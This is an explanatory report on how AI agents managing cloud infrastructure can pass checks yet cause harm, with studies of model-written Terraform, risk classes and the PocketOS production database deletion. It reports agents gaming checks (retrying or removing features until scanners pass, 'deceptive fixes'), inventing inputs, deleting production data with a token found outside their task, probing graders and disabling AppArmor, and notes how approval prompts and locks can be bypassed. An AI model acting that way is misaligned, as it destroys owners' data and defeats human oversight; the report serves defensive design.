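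Once the values missing from the preview are available during execution, Terraform has the plugin predict each change again and compares the result with the preview. Known values must stay the same, but unknown values may become anything of the right type. The bug report *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes* describes a configuration that read from a file whose contents changed when a worker machine was removed, which made Terraform stop with an error. Terraform may already have made other changes by that point in a run.

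After each change, Terraform also compares the result with the prediction and reports an error if a known value differs. The check comes too late to prevent the change. Plugins that use HashiCorp's original development kit are exempt from some of these errors, so a mismatch may go unreported or cause a different error later.

CloudFormation has a safeguard against outdated previews that resembles the serial number. When a user executes one change set, CloudFormation deletes the stack's other change sets because they no longer apply. If an update fails, the user needs a new change set. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that a change set doesn't guarantee a successful update because, for example, the code behind a custom resource can still fail.

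Changing a resource through the web console doesn't invalidate an existing change set. A drift-aware change set reads the live configuration when the user creates it, so it can't show a change that a colleague makes an hour later. Running drift detection just before execution would shorten the time in which a change could go unnoticed. But AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* explains that drift detection compares only properties that the template or its parameters set explicitly, and that checking a stack doesn't check its nested stacks. Drift detection also doesn't lock anything, so a colleague can make another change as soon as it finishes.

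Azure can combine the preview and the deployment in one command, which prints the predicted changes and waits for the user to confirm. If the user answers promptly, little time passes between the preview and the deployment. Microsoft doesn't document any check that the system is unchanged when the user confirms.

None of these safeguards covers the data inside a resource. If another team starts storing customer orders in the database after the agent saves its plan, the configuration and the serial number stay the same, so Terraform will still delete the database when the agent applies the plan.

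## What a plan that passes every check can still get wrong

Suppose the agent revises the cost-cutting plan until it passes every check. The files are valid, a colleague has approved the change request, the dry runs succeed, and the preview correctly lists everything Terraform will do. Running the plan can still leave the service with two copies when it needs five, delete the company's only backup, and replace the orders database with an empty one.

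The argument "it passed, so it is safe to run" depends on three premises:

1. The checks cover the ways in which the plan could do harm.
2. The checks worked from true inputs.
3. The plan passed because it serves the goal behind the checks, and not merely because the agent changed it until it passed.

Most of the evidence on these premises comes from studies of language models writing or repairing configuration files. These models are older than the best ones now available, so their error rates are probably higher than those of current agents. The ways a faulty plan can pass the checks are less likely to have changed.

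### Harms the checks leave out

The result of one check is little guide to the result of the next, even on the same files. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* collected 510 files from each of seven models, with five attempts at each combination of 17 tasks and six prompt versions. The tasks were to create storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks on AWS.

| Model | Passed `terraform validate`, of 510 | Passed `terraform plan`, of valid files | Passed Checkov, detailed prompt | Passed Trivy, detailed prompt |
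|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 435 (85.3%) | 318 (73.1%) | 2 of 146 (1.4%) | 24 of 146 (16.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 410 (80.4%) | 363 (88.5%) | 31 of 134 (23.1%) | 124 of 134 (92.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 401 (78.6%) | 303 (75.6%) | 2 of 106 (1.9%) | 84 of 106 (79.2%) |
| WizardCoder 33B | 397 (77.8%) | 324 (81.6%) | 0 of 121 | 1 of 121 (0.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 249 (48.8%) | 205 (82.3%) | 0 of 82 | 6 of 82 (7.3%) |
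| CodeLlama 13B | 132 (25.9%) | 124 (93.9%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |
| Magicoder 7B | 108 (21.2%) | 82 (75.9%) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last three columns leave out every file that failed `terraform validate`, which makes the weaker models look better than they are. CodeLlama has the best rate for `terraform plan`, but only 124 of its 510 files (24%) passed both commands, compared with 363 (71%) for Claude Opus 4. The scanners also never ran on many of the most complicated designs, because those were the most likely to be invalid.

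The failures in the `terraform plan` column are less serious than their number suggests. Of the 413 files that passed validation but failed this step, 346 failed because the model had declared a variable without giving it a value. The sample file included in half the prompts led the models to do this. Only 67 of the 2,132 valid files failed for another reason, such as misusing a function, although the missing values could have hidden other faults.

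The scanner columns come from prompts that listed the Checkov and Trivy rules and the settings needed to satisfy them. When the prompts didn't mention security, none of the files from the three large commercial models passed Checkov in this comparison, and 11 passed Trivy. These models could evidently write many of the secure settings but didn't include them unless prompted to.

A failed scan is also weak evidence of harm. A file passed Checkov only if it failed no checks, and the most common failure, with 583 cases, was a storage bucket without event notifications, which many buckets don't need. The next most common was a bucket without a copy in another region, which a company may reasonably decide not to pay for. A scanner can therefore reject a harmless file because it lacks notifications, even though it may accept one that deletes a database.

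The choice of denominator matters as much here as it did for files written by people. Zhang and colleagues ran Checkov on the final CloudFormation templates from six models of 2024 and 2025:

| What they counted | Average over six models |
|---|---|
| Individual checks passed | 75.3% |
| Templates with no failed check | 20.2% |
| Templates with no failed check, leaving out those to which no check applied | 8.4% |

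The first figure is close to the 76.5% that Verdet and colleagues found for AWS projects on GitHub, although the two studies used different file formats and tasks.

None of these figures shows how many deployment failures a provider dry run would catch. Zhang and colleagues found that 42.7% of syntactically correct templates failed in real deployments. The most common error, 14.7% of all those recorded, was AWS refusing to create a group of resources because a parameter had no value. A provider can detect a missing value without building anything, but other failures may appear only during construction, and the 42.7% includes both kinds.

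*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) comes closer to separating them. The researchers had models repair faults that Checkov had found in Terraform files, then ran each repaired file through further tests. Of 96 repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 87 passed `terraform validate` but only 38 passed the preview, `terraform plan`. Most of that gap came from the test environment rather than from bad repairs. Many of the 68 files taken from public projects had failed `terraform plan` before any repair, because Terraform couldn't load their dependencies. The researchers had prepared the other 28 files with one deliberate fault each, and 24 of those repairs passed. `terraform plan` also ran with made-up credentials and never contacted AWS, so it couldn't find conflicts with a live account.

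Both kinds of test leave out existing systems. Zhang and colleagues deployed each template in an empty account and removed everything afterwards. This is a sensible way to compare templates, but it can't reveal whether one would delete a customer's database. All three steps of the cost-cutting plan act on resources that already exist, and the harm depends on how customers use them. Even a score of 100% on every test above wouldn't establish that a model can tell an idle disk from one that holds the only backup.

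### False or invented inputs

A missing variable value is harmless because Terraform stops before changing anything. The repair can be more dangerous, because an agent that receives the error "No value for required variable" may make up a value instead of looking it up or asking somebody.

The models in Zhang and colleagues' study sometimes gave a parameter an arbitrary default, such as the name of a login key, though this was one of the less common errors. AWS rejected the name because no such key existed in the account. If an agent instead picks a network identifier that exists but belongs to another team, the provider accepts it, and every later check tests a plan for the wrong network.

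Recorded state can be just as misleading, because engineers also change infrastructure directly through consoles and command-line tools (Yang, Kroening and Chen, 2025), and a refresh doesn't search the account for resources missing from that state.

A missing state file shows how far this can go. Suppose that an engineer moves to a new laptop, copies the company's Terraform files but forgets the state file, and asks an agent to add one server. The preview ends with this line:

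```text
Plan: 41 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Forty of those resources already exist, but Terraform has no record of them. If the agent applies the plan, Terraform builds duplicates of anything that doesn't need a unique name and reports errors for the rest. The engineer then asks the agent to remove the duplicates. The agent finds the old state file in a backup, replaces the new one with it and runs `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. The old file lists the originals, so Terraform deletes the live network, service and database, and leaves the duplicates running.

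The checks would have given these results for the two operations:

| Check | Adding the server without the state file | Running `terraform destroy` with the old state file |
|---|---|---|
| `terraform validate` | passes | passes |
| Policy check on production deletions | passes, because the preview has no deletions | refuses, if the preview goes through the check and the tags are right |
| Request dry run of each deletion | nothing to test | at least confirms that the agent has permission |
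| Change preview | 41 additions | 40 deletions |

Terraform would delete exactly the resources listed in the preview, and a refresh would confirm that they exist. The agent is wrong to believe that the old file describes the duplicates, but none of these checks receives that belief as an input. `terraform destroy` prints the list and prompts for confirmation, but an agent can answer the prompt itself or turn it off with `-auto-approve`.

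In the first operation, the only sign of a problem is that the engineer asked for one server and the preview lists 41 additions. Terraform doesn't receive the engineer's request, so a person or another tool has to compare it with the preview.

### When passing becomes the target

Agents usually respond to a failed check by reading the error, editing the plan and trying again, which makes them much better at passing. Zhang and colleagues' system, IaCGen, returned each error to the model, first as a general hint and then with the full message. Claude 3.5 produced a deployable template on its first attempt for 30.2% of tasks and within 15 attempts for 95.5%. In another experiment, a cloud engineer who could see the reference solutions added specific instructions, and both Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 reached 98% within 25 attempts.

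Agreement with the user's intent was much lower. For a random sample of 51 tasks, an expert listed the resources and settings each template had to contain. 25.5% of Claude 3.5's final templates and 31.4% of Claude 3.7's contained all of them, and the average for the six models was 25.2%. Zhang and colleagues didn't score the first drafts, so these results don't show whether the repairs moved the templates closer to the intent or further away. Some mismatches may also have come from reasonable readings of a vague request. But IaCGen's automatic feedback didn't flag missing resources or settings that the user wanted.

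The feedback can even reward leaving things out. Suppose a template sends an alert whenever somebody deletes an order, and deployment fails because the alert's destination doesn't exist. The agent could clear the error by creating the destination or by removing the alert, and removing the alert is easier.

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested repairs to 70 faulty files, 50 Terraform and 20 Kubernetes. Three models each tried to repair every file in three ways, for 630 runs in total. A repair counted as verified if the file still parsed and Checkov no longer reported the original fault or any new kind of fault. For the Terraform files, 32–50% of single attempts were verified, depending on the model and the prompt. When the models received Checkov's results and had up to two more tries, the range rose to 68–92%.

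One of the files described servers whose disks lacked encryption. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned this repair, shown here without the lines that it left alone:

```hcl
resource "aws_launch_configuration" "lc" {
  associate_public_ip_address = false   # was true
}
```

The first repair removed the servers' public addresses but left their disks unencrypted. Checkov reported the original fault again, and the model added the encryption setting on its second attempt. A person reading the first repair could easily have approved it, because removing a public address looks like a security improvement. If the servers needed those addresses, removing them could also have cut off customers, and none of the three conditions tests for that.

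Chauhan used Checkov both to guide these repairs and to score them. The 92% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, is therefore the share of repairs that passed Checkov after the model had been given Checkov's findings. An independent test might have given a lower figure. A model could also pass by deleting the faulty resource from a file with several resources, since the file would still parse, with the original fault gone and no new one added. Chauhan measured the size of each edit but didn't use it to reject repairs, and doesn't report how many repairs removed something the owner needed.

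Mengistu, Di Rocco and colleagues (2026), in *TerraRepair*, added a separate judgement. Their agent can look up the provider's schema, follow references to related resources and rerun the scanner. On AWS files that their makers had deliberately left insecure, it fixed 78.4% of Checkov's findings to Checkov's satisfaction, compared with 26.6% for a single prompt. An audit of a sample of scanner-approved AWS repairs then judged 78.9% of them correct. If that share holds for the Checkov repairs as a whole, the agent really fixed about

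$$0.784 \times 0.789 \approx 0.62$$

or 62% of the findings, and about one approved repair in five was wrong. The audit has its own weakness. According to the summary *TerraRepair and Tool-Grounded IaC Repair* (2026), the judges were also language models, and their agreement with one another was only moderate. The summary gives a 95% confidence interval of 72.2% to 84.4% for the share of correct repairs.

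The same summary reports an experiment that removed the agent's tools one at a time. Removing the provider schema lookup lowered the rate of scanner-approved fixes by 21.7 percentage points, while removing the scanner rerun lowered it by only 1.1. The rerun may have added so little because the agent already had the scanner's original finding.

*TerraProbe* reports a much more alarming figure, but it is hard to trust. Among 14 repairs to files from public projects, Alsaid and colleagues classed 10 as "deceptive fixes", which clear a scanner's finding but leave the danger in place. Nine of the 10 involve a Checkov rule that they describe as a ban on unlimited access permissions. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* gives the same rule identifier but describes the rule as a requirement to log network traffic. If the second description is correct, the repairs may have been judged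 against the wrong goal.

Repeated repair can also break security checks that passed earlier. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) followed 5,968 runs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote a Terraform file and then had up to five rounds of feedback from `terraform validate` and Checkov. In 13.8% of runs, at least one security check passed in one round and failed in the next. That figure includes partial failures, such as when two buckets are encrypted and a rewrite leaves one of them unencrypted. The figure is 3.3% when counting only checks that went from passing for every resource to failing for every resource.

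Agyekum and Santos prefer the lower figure, 3.3%, because many of the other cases come from the way Checkov reports several resources under one rule. But an unencrypted bucket is a real loss even if another bucket is still encrypted, so 3.3% may be too low. In 79% of the cases in the wider count, the model had restructured the file instead of editing one setting. The average pass rate rose from 73% to 83.4% by the fourth round and then fell to 82.6%, so an agent's last version isn't always its best.

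Success rates after feedback can also leave out files that became invalid during revision. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* sent files back to the models with the scanners' findings, and the share of WizardCoder's valid files that passed Trivy rose from 0.5% to 42.1%. All 397 of WizardCoder's valid files had failed Checkov and so qualified for revision, but only 171 valid files remained afterwards. The 42.1% is therefore about 72 files, or 18% of the original 397.

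A simple calculation shows why a pass on the fifth attempt can mean less than a pass on the first. Suppose that in a share $h$ of tasks the agent has misunderstood the request, so that every version it writes is harmful. Each harmful version has a chance $m$ of getting past the checks, independently of the others, and harmless plans always pass. If the agent may try up to $k$ times, the share of passing plans that are harmful is

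$$\frac{hq}{hq + (1-h)} \qquad \text{where} \qquad q = 1-(1-m)^k$$

With $h = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, about 2% of passing plans are harmful when the agent has one try. The share rises to about 7% with five tries and 10% with unlimited tries, the same as with no checks at all. This calculation assumes that feedback never corrects the misunderstanding. Feedback reduces the harm when the error message identifies the real fault, as in the encryption example. The added harm from retries comes from faults that no message describes. A company can keep some of the checks' benefit by recording every failed attempt and showing the reviewer what the agent changed to turn a refusal into a pass.

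### Saying what must stay true

One reply to all this is to state the goal as invariants, conditions that must stay true, in a form that a program can test. For the company in the example, an obvious one is that the orders database must still exist. A policy check could test this on Terraform's preview:

```text
INVARIANT "the orders database must still exist"
    find azurerm_postgresql_flexible_server.orders in the preview
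    ALLOW if its only action is "no-op" or "update"
    otherwise: DENY
```

This rule asks more than whether the plan contains a deletion, so it also catches the mistake with the missing state file:

| Situation | Action listed for the database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits a tag | update | allow |
| The agent halves the storage, and Terraform replaces the server | delete, create | deny |
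| The agent runs `terraform destroy` | delete | deny |
| The state file is missing | create | deny |
| The preview leaves the database out | none | deny |

In the fourth row, the preview shows that the plan would create a database that should already exist, so the recorded state is wrong. The rule works without a tag, a change request or an explanation from the agent, but it needs a correct list of the databases that matter. It would also block someone with a good reason to replace this database.

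The rule covers only what Terraform does. A direct API call could still delete the database, and a database command could empty its tables without deleting the server. Protection set at the cloud provider can also block deletion through the API. Azure, for example, lets an owner lock a resource against deletion, but an agent with enough permission can remove the lock first. Terraform's similar `prevent_destroy` setting makes it reject any plan that would destroy the resource. The setting is part of the resource's entry in the file, so an agent that deletes the entry also deletes the protection.

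An invariant can also hold but be too weak. An agent looking for savings could cut the database's backup retention period from 35 days to 7. The preview would list an ordinary update and the database would still exist, but the company would lose four weeks of backups. The company would have to state its backup retention requirement separately.

Some invariants can be checked only with measurements or records. A rule that the service must have enough copies for its peak traffic would reject the cut to two, but only if somebody has measured that traffic and each copy's capacity and given both numbers to the check. For the disk, the invariant might be that the company always has at least one backup from which it can restore its orders. Testing that requires a record of what each disk contains.

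Language models can help to write such conditions. The system in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* first turns a request into a structured design with explicit requirements, such as encryption, availability or the region where data must stay. A program converts the design into Terraform, then converts the Terraform back into a design to check whether it kept the requirements. With GPT-5, the system scored 74.0 on a benchmark of Terraform tasks, compared with 54.9 for the same model with retrieved reference material. Without feedback from test deployments, the system scored only 56.9, so the result is little evidence that stating the requirements helps on its own.

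A model working from a request can write down only the requirements stated or implied in it. Under Grynets and colleagues' subtraction, somebody must state whatever a model can't reliably infer. The request "cut our cloud costs", for example, contains nothing about backups. It is therefore better for the people who run the system to write down once the requirements that hold for every request, such as keeping the orders database, than for an agent to work them out each time.

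### Comparing the preview with the request

An invariant protects particular things. A comparison between the preview and the request can catch changes that nobody thought to prohibit. Before running the preview, the agent or a reviewer lists the expected changes $E$. If $P$ is the set of changes in the preview, a program can compute

$$\text{unexpected} = P \setminus E \qquad\qquad \text{missing} = E \setminus P$$

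where $P \setminus E$ means everything in $P$ that isn't in $E$. For the database edit, the agent might expect a single update to the storage size. The preview contains a deletion and a creation, so both are unexpected and the update is missing. For the engineer who asked for one server, 40 of the 41 additions are unexpected.

The agent needs to list the changes it expects before it sees the preview. Otherwise it can copy them from the preview, and the two will always agree. The list also needs enough detail to rule out unintended changes. Deleting the database would satisfy "reduce the database's cost" but not "change the storage size and keep the same server."

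A preview can match the agent's expectations even when the change is a bad idea. If an agent misunderstands a request and plans to shrink a service from six copies to two, it will also expect two copies, and the preview will confirm that. A second person or model could instead write the list of expected changes from the request alone. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, an expert did something similar, listing the resources and settings that each template had to contain. On average, about three-quarters of the final templates failed that test, including many that AWS had accepted. But the lists took so much work to write that the study tested only 51 of its 153 tasks this way.

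Many different plans could satisfy a vague request such as "cut our cloud costs", so the second reader can't list the expected changes without first deciding which costs to cut. Before preparing any files, the agent can propose a narrower request in ordinary language, such as "reduce the shop to two copies at all hours", and ask the company to confirm it. Someone who reads this may object that the shop needs more copies in the evening.

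### What a human reader adds

People can supply facts that no file contains. *TerraRepair and Tool-Grounded IaC Repair* reports that the TerraRepair agent passed 25.4% of findings to a person because it lacked something it needed. In 82.7% of those cases, the missing fact, such as an encryption key's identifier or the destination for logs, was not in the files. An agent that guessed these values might have passed more checks.

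In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding the engineer's instructions raised every model's deployment success rate, by 2.6 to 37.9 percentage points. The engineer worked from a known correct answer, which a reviewer of a real plan doesn't have, so the gain from ordinary review is probably smaller. The figures also cover only deployment, so they don't show whether the engineer's instructions brought the results closer to what users wanted.

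A human reviewer can fail for the same reasons as a program. A reviewer who sees a small edit and passing checks may assume the checks covered everything important. The repair that removed the public addresses would have looked fine to a reviewer who didn't compare it with the original complaint about encryption. A new reviewer may also know no more about an old disk than the agent does.

The agent could ask people about the facts that the plan depends on and no check has confirmed, instead of asking one person, "Do you approve this plan?" That person would have to find every possible fault, including those that software finds better. For the cost-cutting plan, the agent could ask the team that runs the shop how many requests arrive in the busiest hour, the disk's owner whether another copy of its contents exists, and the database's owner whether the company could tolerate losing every order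 in it.

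## How an action's risk class is decided

An agent can't ask the people responsible for the affected systems about every command. Most commands only look something up, and people asked about each one would soon approve them without reading. A company therefore has to sort actions into risk classes by the harm they could do. An action's risk class determines which checks it must pass.

### Five dimensions of harm

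| Dimension | Question | Answer for the disk in the cost-cutting plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can someone undo the effects, at what cost, and until when? | Only if another copy of the contents exists |
| Blast radius | How much of the system, and how many users, could a mistake affect? | One disk, plus anything that relies on its contents |
| Data | Could the action destroy data or expose it to the wrong people? | It destroys data |
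| Permissions | Does the action change who can reach what? | No |
| Environment | Do customers depend on the target, or is it only for testing? | Unknown if the tag is missing or wrong |

Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. If an agent opens a database to the internet for an hour, a colleague can close it with one command but can't take back any data strangers copied in the meantime. Permission changes need their own row because they increase the harm that later actions can do. An agent that gives itself the right to delete disks hasn't destroyed anything yet, but it could now delete one by mistake.

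### Harm, likelihood and confidence

The class describes how bad a mistake would be, not how likely one is. If $p$ is the probability that an action is wrong and $h$ is the cost if it is, the average loss per action is

$$p \times h$$

Suppose a mistaken restart costs \$200 in lost orders and a mistaken deletion costs \$500,000. An agent that gets one restart in 20 wrong loses \$10 per restart on average. If it gets only one deletion in 1,000 wrong, it still loses an average of \$500 per deletion.

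The class depends on $h$ because a company can usually estimate $h$ from facts about its own systems. Small values of $p$ are much harder to measure. An agent that gets one deletion in ten wrong still has about a 4% chance of completing 30 in a row without a mistake, so a month of good results is only weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

The agent's confidence is its own estimate of $p$, based on the same information as the plan. An agent that mistakes a production disk for a test disk may be very confident about deleting it. High confidence therefore shouldn't move an action into a lower class, though low confidence is a good reason to stop and look something up.

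### A scheme with four classes

These four classes are an illustration and not an industry standard:

| Class | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read only | List the disks in an account |
| 2 | Reversible and contained | Restart one server out of six |
| 3 | Reversible, but wide or costly | Restart all six at once |
| 4 | Irreversible, or alters access | Delete the only copy of a database |

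A program or a person can assign the class by working down from the top:

```text
if nobody could undo the effects, or the action alters access:   class 4
otherwise, if it affects many users or is costly to undo:        class 3
otherwise, if it changes anything:                               class 2
otherwise:                                                       class 1

if a fact is missing, assume the answer that gives the higher class
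```

Environment has no line of its own because it changes the answers on the other lines. Deleting a test database that a script can rebuild in two minutes is class 2, while deleting the production database may be class 4. A command that only reads data can also rank above class 1. For example, printing a password alters access if the output reaches someone who shouldn't have it.

In the cost-cutting plan, reducing the service from six copies to two is class 3. Anyone can restore the six copies quickly, but most customers would notice the reduction at the busiest hour. Deleting the disk is class 4 unless the company has another copy of its data. The database edit is also class 4, because Terraform would delete the server and create an empty one.

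### Schemes already in use

IT departments were classifying changes long before agents made them. ITIL is a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* quotes its definition of a change, which covers adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, even indirectly. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide to the current version, describes three kinds:

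- A standard change is routine and low-risk, follows a documented procedure, and has approval in advance.
- A normal change needs an assessment in proportion to its risk, and then authorization.
- An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for instance to resolve a major incident.

The emergency category is based on urgency, so it can contain actions from several of the four classes. For example, restarting a crashed server and overwriting a live database with a backup could both be emergencies.

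The standard category takes likelihood into account as well as harm. In AWS's *Change and release management*, a standard change has a defined trigger and uses actions that are "well known, documented, and proven". This addresses a fair objection to classing actions by harm alone, that doing so ignores a long record of success. But the record applies only to the procedure that was used, so an agent that writes a new command each time can't rely on it, even if the goal is the same. A company could still rely on the record by fixing the command and letting the agent choose only the target from an approved list.

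Cloud vendors also classify individual operations. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* defines five levels: List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. AWS uses them to summarize what a permission policy allows, and they work well for that, but they are a poor substitute for risk classes. The middle column here comes from AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2*:

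| EC2 operation | AWS access level | Class in the four-class scheme |
|---|---|---|
| `DescribeAddresses` | List | 1 |
| `CreateSnapshot` | Write | 2 |
| `DeleteSnapshot` | Write | 4, if it is the only backup |
| `DeleteVolume` | Write | 4, if no other copy exists |
| `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress` | Write | 4 |

Making a backup and deleting one have the same level. The last operation adds a firewall rule that lets traffic in, but it isn't classed as Permissions management because AWS's definition of that level excludes network controls.

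The vendors' operations agents have categories closer to the four classes. Microsoft blocks Azure SRE Agent from running deletions and, to prevent credential leaks, any command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys. But Microsoft lists creating a role assignment, which grants permissions, as a write command, the same category as restarting a web application.

According to AWS documentation that Takayama quotes, AWS's operations agent refuses three kinds of operation even if a person approves them: deletion, changing a permissions boundary, and passing a role to a service. A permissions boundary limits what an identity can ever do, and may be what constrains the agent. Passing a role is refused because the service could then act with permissions that the agent lacks. AWS's ready-made policy for the agent, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), also withholds nearly all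 access to nine services that manage accounts, identities and credentials.

Vendors classify messages differently. AWS's *Agent guardrail controls* covers AWS FinOps Agent, a preview product for managing cloud costs. The agent's only "read-write" actions are creating a ticket, commenting on one and posting to the chat service Slack. In Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the mode that requires approval for infrastructure changes doesn't require it for emails or posts to Teams, Microsoft's chat service. Although a message can't delete a server, it can disclose customer data to the wrong people, and the sender can't undo that.

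Microsoft recommends setting an agent's autonomy by environment. The agent should need approval to act on production incidents, but can act autonomously on incidents in staging (a copy of the system used for rehearsals) and development. Incident response plans are autonomous by default, however, so a company has to change the setting to follow the advice for production.

### One command, several classes

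Deleting a disk can be class 3 if the company has a backup, although restoring it takes time and recovers everything only if the disk hasn't changed since the backup. An untested backup is weaker evidence that the deletion can be reversed, so the deletion belongs in class 4 until somebody has restored a backup successfully. In the Railway forum thread *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, the hosting company's staff confirmed that a customer's backups from April 2026 were safe, but the customer couldn't use them because each restore created a disk that never connected to the database and that the platform then removed.

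The risk of a restart depends more on the number of servers than on the command. Suppose a service needs five of its six servers, as the shop does at its busiest. Restarting one does no harm, restarting two together causes a backlog, and restarting all six stops the service. A table that classes "restart" without counting the targets would give all three the same risk class. A restart can also undo a repair that somebody made to the running system without saving the new configuration.

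The third case is a firewall edit that changes a few characters:

```hcl
cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]    # previously ["10.0.0.0/16"]
```

The edit changes the rule from admitting only a range of private addresses, such as the company's own network, to admitting the whole internet. It belongs in class 4 because it alters access. Reversibility and blast radius alone would suggest class 2, since the edit costs nothing, interrupts nobody and takes seconds to reverse. The scheme also puts the reverse edit in class 4, which is simple but probably too strict, because narrowing access could lock out customers but wouldn't expose anything.

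### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. The founder, Crane, wrote about it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials didn't match. According to Crane, it decided on its own to fix this by deleting a volume, which is what Railway, the company's hosting provider, calls a disk.

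The agent searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent Railway one call, which contained the token and this instruction:

```text
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The volume held the production database. Crane reported that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, so the latest copy he could restore was three months old. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments used the volume. A language model's later account of its own behaviour may not describe what caused it, but the deletion clearly affected more than staging.

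Crane posted on the Sunday that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive getting involved, and the chief executive confirmed this, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also reports that all the data was recovered. Before then, rental companies had spent Saturday serving customers whose bookings they couldn't see, while Crane reconstructed reservations from payments, calendars and emails.

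The class of the deletion depended on facts that the call didn't contain:

| Fact | What was true at the time |
|---|---|
| What the volume held | The production database |
| Whether the customer could undo the deletion | Not through the API, although a deletion through Railway's web dashboard had a 48-hour delay |
| What happened to the backups | The deletion extended to them |
| What the token could reach | Everything in the account |
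| Whether Railway had other copies | Yes, "disaster backups" stored elsewhere |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they couldn't, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment. Abdelwahab accepts that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

The successful recovery doesn't put the deletion in class 3, because Railway kept the disaster backups for events such as hardware failures, and customers had no reason to count on them after a deletion. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same call, and a Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A later customer who had lost data to a database command cited the PocketOS recovery when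 asking for help, and was told in one reply that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*).

Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard, so `volumeDelete` can now be class 3. It is not class 2, because the database stops working until somebody restores it. The class 3 rating applies only during those 48 hours, because the deletion becomes irreversible if nobody notices it by then.

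### Who assigns the class

An agent can class its own actions. AWS describes an add-on skill for its agent that sorts software changes into Critical, High and Moderate risk according to what they touch, such as payments or login systems. An agent can use context that a table lacks, such as a colleague's note explaining what a disk is for. But if the agent is mistaken about the target of an action, the mistake affects both the plan and the risk class. If the PocketOS agent had classed its own deletion, it would probably have classed it as a harmless change to staging.

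A fixed table assigns risk classes without relying on the agent's beliefs. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* describes rules for Azure SRE Agent that match a tool's name and the arguments the agent passes to it. A table with the single entry "`volumeDelete` is class 4" would have classified the PocketOS deletion correctly without any knowledge of the volume, but it would also have put every deletion of an empty test volume in class 4. Someone has to update the table as platforms change, and an override can defeat it. In Azure SRE Agent, a customer's script that returns "allow" overrides even a rule that denies a tool everywhere.

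The output of a change preview can determine the risk class of a configuration edit, such as the database edit in the cost-cutting plan. However, a preview doesn't show what the database contains, and a direct API call such as `volumeDelete` has no preview.

These methods miss different things, so a company can use all of them and keep the highest result:

$$\text{class} = \max(\text{table},\ \text{preview},\ \text{agent})$$

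Under this rule, the agent can raise an action's class but can't lower it. To lower it, somebody has to supply a fact from a source the agent doesn't control, such as a record of a successful test restore. The rule will sometimes be too cautious. If most of a company's actions are in class 4, the company needs better facts about its systems, or people will start approving everything.

### Plans with many steps

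A plan should have at least the class of its most harmful step. Sometimes it needs a higher one, because one step can remove the safeguard that another relies on. Suppose a company has a database and one tested backup. Deleting the database is class 3 because the backup exists, and deleting the backup may look acceptable because the database exists. A plan that does both is class 4. A classifier therefore has to assess each step against the state that earlier steps would leave, and then assess the combined result. Without the assessment of the combined result, an agent could restart forty servers through forty separate class 2 calls.

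Long plans also give mistakes more chances to occur. If each of $n$ steps has a probability $p$ of causing harm, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For forty steps with $p = 0.005$, or 0.5%, this is

$$1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 0.18$$

or about 18%. To bring the figure for the whole plan down to 1%, each step would need a probability of about 0.025%, which is twenty times lower.

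The steps of one plan usually aren't independent, because they come from the same agent and the same reading of the request. In a plan of forty steps, each with a 0.5% chance of being harmful, the chance of any harm is 20% if no two steps ever fail together. If a single misunderstanding makes either all the steps harmful or none of them, the chance is only 0.5%, but all forty then fail at once. The average number of harmful steps is 0.2 however the failures are related. If the plan deletes forty disks, the rare case in which all forty deletions are wrong may ruin the company.

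### Risky actions in InfraBench

Tests of agents on real infrastructure give some idea of how often they take risky actions. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, gave 18 combinations of model and agent software 12 repair and deployment tasks, with three attempts at each. The agents had full administrator rights. Logs were available for 515 attempts, containing 16,511 commands. A language model reviewed candidate commands for seven kinds of danger, and 27 ended up with a flag:

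| Kind of action | Flagged commands | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Probing the test's grading system | 22 | Running the grading script, downloading the published solution |
| Destructive file operations | 3 | Deleting live data from a database, wiping a machine so that it would rejoin its cluster |
| Bypassing security | 2 | Switching off AppArmor, which limits what programs can do, because one of its profiles caused trouble |

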